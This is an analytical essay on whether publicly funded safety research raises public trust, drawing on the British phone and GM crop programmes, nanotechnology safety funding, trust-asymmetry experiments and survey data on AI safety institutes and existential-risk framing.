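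The order of the questions may also have mattered. Judging by the question numbers, the 2006 interviewers asked which devices give off electromagnetic fields, and whether the fields worried people, before asking what affects health. The five items that rose by more than ten points are all sources of such fields. Household equipment rose most, by 23 points, although no government had warned people about appliances such as vacuum cleaners. The rise is therefore poor evidence that official warnings about phones frightened Europeans. It is also poor evidence about Britain, where fewer people than the European average thought that phones or masts affected their health, despite the most famous precautionary report on the subject.

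Opinion moved the other way after 2006. Eurobarometer's *Electromagnetic Fields* (2010) found that concern about the health risks of these fields had fallen by 14 percentage points in Britain, compared with 2 points across the EU. The MTHR committee had published its reassuring report in between, so it would be easy to credit the research.

There are good reasons to doubt that publicly funded research reduced concern about phones in Britain. Only 8% of people there said they had received any information about the health risks of electromagnetic fields, among the lowest shares in Europe. Malta had an equally low share, and concern there fell by 20 points. Across the EU, 55% of people who had received information were concerned, against 44% of those who had not, although Eurobarometer notes that worried people may look for more information.

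Power lines are a better check, because the programme studied phones and masts but not them. The share of Britons who thought that masts affected their health to a large extent fell by 13 points between 2006 and 2010, while the share who thought the same of power lines fell by 10. If the research had caused the decline, concern about masts should have fallen much more than concern about power lines. The three-point difference could easily be sampling error in national samples of about a thousand people. A general loss of interest in the subject seems a more likely cause of both declines than the research. Good news about phones could also have calmed people about power lines, since both produce electromagnetic fields, but very few people had heard any such news.

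The only British series that starts before the Stewart report is also about power lines. EMFs.info publishes these polls, which Ipsos MORI carried out for National Grid, the owner of the high-voltage network in England and Wales. The share of people concerned about the health effects of power lines was 10% in 1999, 13% in 2001, and 10% again in 2003 and 2006. It dropped to 5% in 2009, when swine flu may have distracted people, and was still 5% in 2017.

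The increase in 2001 fits Burgess's account, since the Stewart report and the leaflet had come out the year before. However, in March 2001 government advisers reported a possible link between strong magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia, which is a more direct reason to worry about power lines. The increase had disappeared two years later. By 2017, 7% of people were concerned about the health effects of mobile phones, compared with 33% for air pollution.

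These figures show no lasting alarm after the British government began funding research on phones, and no sign that the findings reassured people.

### Genetically modified crops: when the research finds harm

The phone programme found nothing wrong with the signals it tested. Britain's research on GM crops was less reassuring. In 1999 the government commissioned the Farm Scale Evaluations, which cost about £6 million, to test whether growing GM beet, maize and oilseed rape that could survive a powerful weedkiller would harm farmland wildlife. Scientists from public research institutes ran the trials, and an independent steering committee supervised them. On some 60 or more farms for each crop, the farmer sowed half a field with the GM variety and the other half with a conventional variety, and the researchers counted weeds, seeds and insects in both halves.

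A Royal Society journal published the results for the spring-sown crops in a set of papers on 16 October 2003. The halves of fields sown with GM beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies than the conventional halves, while GM maize had more weeds. In beet and rape, the genetic modification let farmers use a weedkiller that removed more of the plants on which insects and birds depend, though the modification itself did not poison anything. The good result for maize was harder to interpret because most farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to ban. A 2005 paper reported fewer bees and butterflies in winter-sown GM rape.

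The government held its public debate before the main results came out. "GM Nation?" ran in June and July 2003 under an independent steering board, with hundreds of local meetings. About 37,000 people chose to return questionnaires, and more than half of them wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. Nick Pidgeon, Wouter Poortinga and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,363 people carried out for the debate's official evaluation and found much softer opinions. In that survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the others were undecided or ambivalent.

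The organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the subject. They met, spent two weeks finding out about GM crops for themselves, and met again. By then they were more uneasy about the risks, although they also saw more merit in some possible benefits, such as medical uses. Learning about the technology did not make them trust it, at least while the official research was unfinished and much of the other material came from people arguing for one side.

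The tr
ial findings were published in October, after people had filled in the questionnaires that summer, and there was no second debate in which to consider them. Earlier publication might not have helped the crops' reputation, since two of the three results were bad.

Ministers acted on the findings. In March 2004 Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, opposed the commercial growing of the GM beet and rape and accepted the maize subject to conditions. Within weeks Bayer, the company behind the maize, abandoned its plans to sell it in Britain. People who had feared that the government would approve these crops without proper scrutiny might reasonably have trusted it more afterwards, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did. The nearest large surveys before and after the results, Eurobarometer's of 2002 and 2005, cannot isolate the effect of the trials because so much else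 happened between them, including the public debate and a trade dispute with the United States.

The European Union has a longer record, and its findings mostly favoured the technology. In *A Decade of EU-funded GMO Research* (2010), the European Commission reported that since 1982 it had spent more than €300 million on the safety of genetically modified organisms, funding over 130 projects that involved more than 500 independent research groups. The Commission's main conclusion was that these organisms are not in themselves riskier than the products of conventional plant breeding.

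European support for GM food declined between 1996 and 2010 in the Eurobarometer surveys, despite a partial recovery in between. In early 2010, 61% disagreed that governments should encourage the development of GM food and 23% agreed. Blaming the research would be a mistake, because supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their shelves, campaigners had destroyed crops, and memories of BSE, or mad cow disease, had made people suspicious of official statements about food. The Commission also didn't publish its overall summary until December 2010, months after the survey.

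Government policy also conflicted with the research. In 2008 France banned the only GM maize that European farmers then grew in any quantity, and Germany did the same in 2009. A German who heard about both the research and the ban would have learned that scientists considered such crops no riskier than others, but that the government was keeping one out of the fields. The €300 million of reassuring research was unlikely to outweigh the ban's effect on public opinion.

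In 2017, the most recent of the polls for National Grid found that only 13% of people in Britain were concerned about the health effects of GM crops. That is nearly twice the figure for phones, even though far fewer people had direct contact with GM crops. Familiarity may have reduced concern about phones more than the research did, because almost everyone owned one and could see that it was useful.

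### Nanotechnology: research that the public did not follow

By the official count, US federal agencies increased spending on environmental, health and safety research on nanotechnology from about $35 million in 2005, about 3% of their nanotechnology budget, to about $90 million in 2010. The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated the work, which was spread across agencies responsible for the environment, workplaces, medicine and basic science.

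Critics doubted the official count of safety spending. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, reviewed the projects for 2006 and classed only about $13 million as highly relevant to risk, while the government had counted nearly $38 million. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the federal plan lacked essential elements of a research strategy. Announcing a sum for safety research can therefore lead to an argument about whether the money is really for safety, and people who hear that argument may end up less confident than if they had heard nothing.

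The findings varied by material. Scientists at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, for example, found that carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres, could inflame and scar the lungs of mice. In 2013 the institute recommended a very low limit on how much workers breathe in, but it had no power to enforce it. Most of the research appeared piecemeal in technical journals and agency bulletins. There was no equivalent of the two MTHR reports, which told the public what a whole programme had found.

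For *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (2005), Jane Macoubrie brought together 177 people in three American cities, gave them background material on nanotechnology and its regulation, and asked what would make them trust the government on the subject. They had little confidence that the government could manage the risks, and many mentioned earlier products that had turned out to be dangerous after years on the market. More than half wanted controls beyond voluntary standards, while about one in ten thought voluntary standards were enough.

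When Macoubrie asked how the government and industry could earn more trust, participants mainly wanted safety tests before products went on sale and more information for consumers. They also wanted the testing to be independent. All of this requires research, so her study is probably the best support for the safeguard effect in the nanotechnology literature. But a research grant cannot keep an unsafe product off the market, as testing before sale can. Participants were predicting their own reactions, as in the surveys about AI, and Macoubrie did not check later whether the growth in safety research had changed their minds.

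Few people probably noticed the increase in funding for nanotechnology safety research. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies commissioned a national poll every year from 2006 to 2009, and each time roughly seven in ten adults or more said they had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. No survey measured trust in nanotechnology products before and after the increase, so its effect on the few who did notice is unknown.

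### Results that a funder cannot promise

The British phone committee took care to keep ministers and companies from influencing its findings. A reassuring result would not have carried much weight without that independence, but it also meant that nobody could know in 2000 whether the result would be reassuring. The government that paid for the crop trials couldn't know the result in advance either, and its scientists found harm. A minister who promises that safety research will build confidence in a product is therefore predicting what the research will find.

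Such promises have a more general problem. Suppose someone believes that a product has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a study would detect the danger half the time if it existed and would never raise a false alarm. In 100 imagined worlds that fit this belief, the product is dangerous in 20.

1. In 10 of the 100 worlds, the study finds the danger, and this person's belief that the product is dangerous rises from 20% to 100%.
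2. In the other 90, it finds nothing. The product is still dangerous in 10 of those 90, so the belief falls to about 11%.
3. Averaged over all 100 worlds, the belief is still 20%.

Other figures give the same result. People who revise their beliefs consistently cannot expect a study, on average, to make them think a product is safer than they think it is now. They should expect a good chance of slight reassurance and a small chance of a severe shock. The study can predictably reassure the public only if people are more worried than the evidence warrants, or if someone uses the findings to make the product safer or keep it off the market.

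The first condition may have held for phones, but the reassurance was late, qualified and little noticed. The crop trials met the second condition, because ministers refused to approve the crops that did damage in the trials. That refusal could raise trust in the government, but it is unlikely to raise trust in GM beet.

AI safety research has the advantage of speed over these programmes. Researchers can test a new model in weeks, while a study of phones and cancer had to wait for people to grow older. But phone signals stayed much the same for years, so a finding from 2007 still applied to a phone owner in 2010. An AI company may replace a model within months of a test. If the public hears the result only after that, a good result no longer applies to the system people are using, and the company may already have fixed any fault the test found.

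## Why the effect depends on trust in the funder

Suppose a government, a university and an AI company each announce £10 million for research on keeping AI under human control. Even if the work is identical, people will probably draw different conclusions. They may think that the government knows of an undisclosed danger, that the university's scientists are curious, and that the company wants good publicity. Who announces the research also matters, since a minister may announce work that a professor carries out and a company helps to fund.

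Trust in the funder can strengthen both the danger signal and the safeguard effect, so more trust does not always make the news more reassuring. Suppose three people each think there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and so expect a harm of 0.30, before they hear that the government has funded the research.

- Anna thinks the government is four times as likely to fund the research if AI is dangerous as if it is not, and she expects the research to remove 60% of the harm. Her belief that AI is dangerous rises to 63%, but the harm she expects falls to 0.25.
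- Ben thinks governments fund whatever is fashionable, and he expects nothing from the research. His figure stays at 0.30.
- Carla agrees with Anna that the government must know something, but thinks it is too close to the companies to do much. She expects the research to remove 10% of the harm, and her figure nearly doubles, to 0.57.

The complete cynic is unmoved. The news alarms Carla, who believes the government about the danger but not about the protection.

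### Trust is easier to lose than to gain, up to a point

The psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known case that trust is fragile. In the study behind *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he and his colleagues asked 103 people how much each of 45 statements about the managers of a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in those managers. Some statements were good news, such as careful record keeping, and others were bad, such as covering up a problem.

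*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) describes a reanalysis of the answers on a scale from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic's explanation was that bad events tend to be specific and visible, whereas another day without an accident hardly counts as an event.

If trust in AI works like trust in nuclear power, an institute will lose more trust by missing a dangerous fault than it gains from a careful test. The good news that raised trust most in Slovic's list was that a local board could close the plant, while news that the plant was following regulations came near the bottom. An institute with no power to withdraw a model may therefore struggle to gain trust.

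Later experiments gave more encouraging results. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, distinguished single events from general policies. In a new experiment on nuclear power, a bad event lowered trust by 1.55 points on a scale from −3 to +3, while a good event raised it by only 0.83. But good policies raised trust by 1.69, about as much as bad policies lowered it (1.68). For the drug industry, which people feared less, good policies had a bigger effect than bad ones.

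Existing beliefs also matter. In *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues found that people's reactions to news about nuclear power or food depended on how much they already trusted the industry. Those who trusted nuclear managers gained more trust from good news, while those who did not found bad news more informative. Shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, Eiser surveyed people living about 16 km from a nuclear plant. When he and his colleagues contacted them again afterwards, opinion had shifted only modestly against nuclear power.

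News of a research programme might affect trust more than Slovic's average suggests, because a programme is more like a policy than an event. But a research grant doesn't require an AI company to change how it operates, whereas a good policy at a nuclear plant, such as training employees carefully, changes how the plant runs.

### Whether trust in regulators makes people accept a technology

People who trust the regulator of a technology also tend to accept the technology. Officials usually assume that trust leads to acceptance by making the risk seem smaller. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, call this the causal chain account. They compared it with an "associationist" view, in which people answer every question about a technology according to their general feeling about it. Someone who dislikes GM food may call it risky, useless and badly regulated without knowing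 who regulates it.

If the associationist view is right, a person's general feeling about GM food produces their answers about trust and risk, so it should account for much of the connection between those answers. Researchers can check this with surveys. Once they know how much a person likes GM food, knowing the person's trust in regulators should help them little in predicting perceived risk.

In three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people's general feeling about it accounted for much of the connection between perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust in regulation and acceptance. They concluded that trust expresses people's acceptance of GM food rather than causing it. In *A critical account of the relationship between institutional trust, risk perception*, Boecker and Nocella reached a similar conclusion from consumer surveys in Italy and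 Germany.

If this holds for AI, it would undermine the case for funding safety research to win trust. A well-respected institute would not make people like AI more. People who already liked AI would assume the institute was doing a good job, and people who disliked AI would assume the opposite. The strong link that Gillespie and colleagues found between believing in safeguards and trusting AI could arise in the same way.

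I think the question is still open, because surveys are poor at separating cause from effect. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, makes this point about the whole field, calls for experiments, and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people surveyed. GM food may also be a special case, since shoppers could avoid it. Job applicants cannot easily avoid an AI system that an employer uses to sort applications, so they may have to think harder about who is checking it.

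Some evidence supports that last idea. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated an influential study of 90 students, which had found that trust in authorities was linked to perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about the subject. They did not find the same result with 1,070 participants and 33 risks. Further analyses suggested that trust may matter more when people have direct experience of a threat and feel they lack control over it. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, so the idea still needs testing. If it is right, trust in a safety institute should matter most for people who are subject to AI decisions they cannot challenge.

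### Caution, skill and openness

White and Eiser also studied what a risk manager can do to gain trust. They borrowed a scheme from experiments in which people try to spot a faint light in a dark room. Applied to an institute that tests an AI model, it gives four outcomes:

| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The institute warns | Hit | False alarm |
| The institute does not warn | Miss | All clear |

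A more skilled institute is more often right, both when it warns of a danger and when it says there is none. A more cautious one warns on weaker evidence, so it misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. White and Eiser added openness, meaning whether the managers tell the public what happened. They expected people to reward skill, caution and openness separately.

In White and Eiser (2006), *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, they tested this with eight kinds of event, an open and a closed version of each outcome. Eiser and White give the details of an experiment in which 64 people judged the managers of a nuclear plant. Trust rose by 0.22 points on average when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. It rose by 0.37 when they had treated a situation as dangerous, and fell by about 0.96 when they had treated it as safe. (The paper prints the last figure as 1.96,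 which does not fit its other averages.)

Skill made no clear difference to trust, mainly because of the open false alarm, in which a faulty warning system led managers to shut down the plant and warn residents. This mistake raised trust more than an open hit did. A hidden miss lowered trust the most, while trust fell much less when managers admitted a serious miss.

A safety institute should therefore gain more trust by publishing a warning that proves unnecessary than by keeping quiet about a danger. But the same warning would probably make people less willing to rely on the model, at least until the institute withdrew it. A minister who funds the institute to speed up the adoption of AI may find that the warnings that earn the institute trust also slow adoption.

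The experiment also made caution look harmless, because nobody in it lost electricity or wages from the shutdown. A false alarm about an AI model could take away a tool that millions of people use. Eiser and White acknowledged that people might tolerate one false alarm but not several in a row, a possibility they had not tested. In another of their experiments, a single doctor's mistake slightly lowered trust in doctors generally. One institute's failure could likewise damage the reputation of other institutes, including those in other countries.

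### How trust relates to support for slowing AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence on AI itself. It uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, before any state AI safety institute existed. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in governments as part of the AI system was 3.09, and trust in companies was 3.42.

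The researchers then looked at policies to slow down AI development and to ban certain advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude. The figures control for the other attitudes in the model and for age, sex, politics and similar characteristics.

| | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI | Slowing AI, with perceived risk in the model | Banning advanced AI, with perceived risk in the model |
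|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

On the seven-point scale, 0.23 standard deviations is just over a third of a point. Trust in government and trust in companies correlate with opposite policy preferences. People who trust the government may think it can make a slowdown work, and people who trust the companies may see no need for one.

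Two of the three questions in the measure of government trust were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone could believe they do and still distrust them. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the links with both policies fell to 0.09.

The opposite signs also appear only after the statistical adjustment. On the single question, people who trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust companies (0.68) and AI technologies (0.62). More trust in government goes with more support for slowing down only among people with similar trust in companies and in AI.

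Those high correlations resemble the pattern Poortinga and Pidgeon found for GM food. A general liking or dislike of AI could have shaped all the answers, but the correlations would also fit the idea that a trusted government makes AI seem trustworthy. The survey cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations because it measured everything at once. People who wanted a slowdown for other reasons may also have persuaded themselves that governments could deliver one. Bullock and colleagues say that their data cannot test causes.

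### Whom Americans trust to manage AI

Since 2023, trust in the American government on AI has followed party lines, but the parties have changed places. The figures in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) come from a survey on 17–23 February 2026. These are the shares with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center:

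| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 74% |

The change followed Donald Trump's return to the presidency and was already visible in a March 2025 Pew survey, cited by The Next Web (2026), in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Many people seem to have been judging whoever was in office. An announcement that reassured Democrats in 2024 might have made them suspicious in 2026, even if the scientists and the budget were the same.

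In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI itself rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats over much the same period. We would expect this if trust in the government affected trust in AI. But Republicans may instead have become more confident in AI because their president was promoting it.

Companies do not benefit much from distrust of the government. In the same Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 people. When asked about the development of data centres, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest, and 59% did not trust the national government at all. Yet 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.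 People can want the government to regulate AI without trusting it, perhaps because they trust companies even less.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a September New York Times/Siena poll. In early October, Navigator Research found a small Democratic lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that most voters thought the administration and Congress did not take AI's risks seriously enough (quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

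People tend to trust independent experts on AI more than government or industry. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry. A new federal agency got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues also found more confidence in universities than in governments or technology companies. So a government might gain more trust by funding university researchers and letting them announce their own results than by announcing everything itself.

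### How independent the institutes are

A state safety institute cannot be independent of the government that funds it, and it also has ties to the companies whose models it tests. The backers of the Alignment Project, the British institute's grant programme, include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Britain's phone research also took industry money, but an independent committee chose the projects. Companies can help pay for research without controlling it if someone else decides what to study and publishes the results.

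Staff move between the institutes and the companies. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American institute, had led research at OpenAI on making AI follow human intentions. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. An institute needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most of those people have worked for the companies that build them. But a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to judge its models leniently.

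The institutes have also relied on companies for access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, when no law in Britain or the United States required such access. A company that disliked an institute's conclusions could refuse to cooperate next time.

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. In February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tested, on using AI in public services. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with burdensome regulation and made the centre the industry's main point of contact in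 government for testing.

These ties support the charge that the institutes have been captured, meaning that they have come to serve the industry they were set up to check. On this view, the institutes give companies official approval, study the risks the companies are happy to discuss, and avoid conclusions that would make them lose access. The new names make the charge easier to believe, particularly the American one, which replaced "safety" with "innovation".

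The British institute's reply rests partly on the limits of its role. The government said from the beginning that the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change with its name. Voluntary access can also be defended on practical grounds, because testers can find a fault before the public encounters it only if a company lets them in early. An institute that kept its distance from companies might have to wait until the product was on sale.

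I find this defence stronger on safety than on public trust. Early access can make a model safer even if the public never hears about it. But suppose an institute finds a serious fault, agrees to keep it confidential, and the company releases the model anyway. If the fault then hurts people and the public learns that the institute knew, the case will resemble the hidden miss that did the most damage to trust in White and Eiser's experiment.

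An institute could reduce this danger by agreeing with each company, before testing begins, which results it will publish and when. Some companies might then refuse to take part. Testing fewer models with the freedom to publish may be better for public trust than testing every model in secret, although testing every model might catch more faults.

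## Long-term risk, horizon scanning and attitudes to present AI

Much AI safety research concerns systems that do not exist yet, whereas ministers want people to trust the systems they already use. People could respond to news about a distant danger in three ways. They could become warier of present AI, so that someone who reads about a machine escaping human control trusts the assistant on their phone less. They could be distracted by the distant danger and worry less about present harms such as biased decisions and false information. Or they could judge the two separately, so that fear of future systems does not change their attitude to present ones.

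A government that wants to build confidence should hope that people keep their views of long-term risks and present AI separate. If long-term risks distract people from present AI, they might become more relaxed about AI products, but only because they are less alert to real faults.

### What headlines about extinction do to present worries

The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real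 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Everyone then rated what AI might do. The table shows how the ratings of people who had read the existential headlines differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
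|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The only sign of distraction is the −0.42 in May, which was borderline after the adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe. The University of Zurich published the results with Gilardi's conclusion that the public need not choose between discussing immediate harms and discussing catastrophic risks.

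The headlines may also have affected beliefs about immediate harm, a spillover that has attracted less attention. In February, they increased belief that AI could cause immediate harm nearly two-thirds as much as belief that it could cause a catastrophe. In June, belief in immediate harm rose about half as much as belief in catastrophe, although that rise could be due to chance. Six of the seven reported estimates for immediate harm are positive, counting one on a ten-point scale that the table leaves out among the seven. Several come from the same people, so the six positive results aren't independent confirmations.

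*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, welcomes the result and argues that worries about AI generally do not compete with one another. This should reassure people who feared that talk of long-term risk would distract from concerns about present AI, but such talk could also lower confidence in present AI if one worry reinforces another.

The experiments measured 19 outcomes, including feelings towards AI and support for governing it. They did not measure trust, which can change independently of worry. The headlines described a danger but no protection against it, whereas news of safety research mentions both. Participants answered soon after reading, so the results cannot show whether the extra worry lasted until the next day.

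### From worry to trust

Other experiments come closer to trust, although none of them combines a trust question with a warning about extinction.

In May 2024 an American team ran a framing experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025. The team showed 829 people a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI and 877 people a similar article on its risks. A control group of 1,330 read only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, so the risks were mostly everyday ones, such as the risk that students might stop learning to write.

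On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's view of AI's future effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it further by 0.67. The article about benefits raised the same ratings by 0.40 and 0.24, so the article about risks had two to three times as large an effect.

The article about risks also reduced people's agreement, by 0.22 points, that science can overcome almost any problem. The article about benefits did not increase it. Because safety research is a kind of science, warnings about AI risk may also weaken confidence in publicly funded safety research.

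These effect estimates may be somewhat too high. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient, or more interested in AI, than the control group.

A single sentence about extinction had much less effect. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read that it "could spell the end of humanity". The mock article was far longer and more concrete, so either difference could explain its larger effect.

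Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) measured trust in two German experiments, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article, and those whose version stressed progress trusted AI more than those whose version stressed risk. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot instead, and the framing affected trust only indirectly, through how afraid people felt. The researchers call the effects modest. They compared risk with progress, so it is unclear how much the warnings lowered trust and how much the good news raised it. But the second experiment suggests that framing may matter less when people are using the AI themselves, as they do with deployed systems.

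*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) seems from its title to answer the question directly. In March and April 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,491 people from a panel that represents American adults. Half read three paragraphs about AI, covering the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a program that detects cervical cancer, and companion chatbots such as Replika. The other half read about science without AI in the same fields: how babies learn language from rhythm, an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer, and the brain chemistry of love. After each paragraph, people said how much they trusted the advance.

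Participants trusted the AI advances less than the other scientific advances, by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. But every participant read some news, so the experiment cannot show whether learning about AI changes trust in it. The comparison is also sometimes uneven, because people can accept a finding about dopamine without doing anything, whereas a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner requires their involvement.

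The gap was five times as wide for companion chatbots as for cancer detection, which suggests that people judge AI largely by what it is for. This supports the idea that they can judge a present product separately from a distant danger. Nikolova and Angrisani's estimates imply that fear accounts for about 16% of the gap for language, 7% for medicine and 10% for relationships. These figures are rough, because the researchers did not assign fear at random, but they suggest that people distrust particular uses mostly for reasons other than fear.

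Expectations about future AI can also support trust in current AI. Kreps and colleagues found that people use AI they do not trust, and that one of their main justifications is that they expect later versions to be more trustworthy. Long-term safety research might strengthen that expectation, while warnings that nobody knows how to control later versions might weaken it.

### Warnings that people shrug off

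Warnings about extinction may affect people less than their authors or critics assume. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings fail to mobilise the public. They want people to demand tighter rules on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

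Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to relate to a disaster that has no precedent in anyone's life. The message test did not check any of these, but search data fit the general picture. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even around the Bletchley Park summit, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

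The test ranked messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message might still frighten people. A "compelling" message is also not necessarily an alarming one, and the researchers did not ask about trust. But if many people do dismiss talk of extinction, news that a government is funding research to prevent it will neither alarm nor reassure them much.

Since then, concern about human extinction from AI has grown among American liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

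Warnings about AI were unusually frequent that September, and some came from the industry. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered a Politico poll on the same subject. "Terrified" is probably too strong, since a person can rate a risk as moderate without being very afraid of it. In YouGov's poll of 18–21 September, 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, which put them between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry had also grown in Britain after a week of warnings.

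There is only weak evidence that views of everyday AI soured at the same time, as they should have if fear spilled over easily. Quinnipiac and Navigator Research found no such change among Americans in September and early October. In Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, half the public uses AI every week despite concerns, mainly about privacy and trust. People can also keep using AI while disliking the companies that make it. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

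Weekly use is a weak measure of trust, because some people have to use AI at work. Still, these polls fit separation better than strong spillover, and they don't rule out the small spillover that Hoes and Gilardi's figures suggest.

### Does a long-term focus alienate people or suit the industry?

The complaint that distant dangers crowd out present ones predates the recent polls. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, one expert said that superintelligence makes for vivid stories and is easy to talk about, but is not necessarily the greatest risk. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee said in 2024 that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate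 problems, such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further and argues that the distraction is deliberate. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that follows automated decision-making in Europe. He recalls that American tobacco executives decided in December 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, he says, have a new strategy of talking about enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

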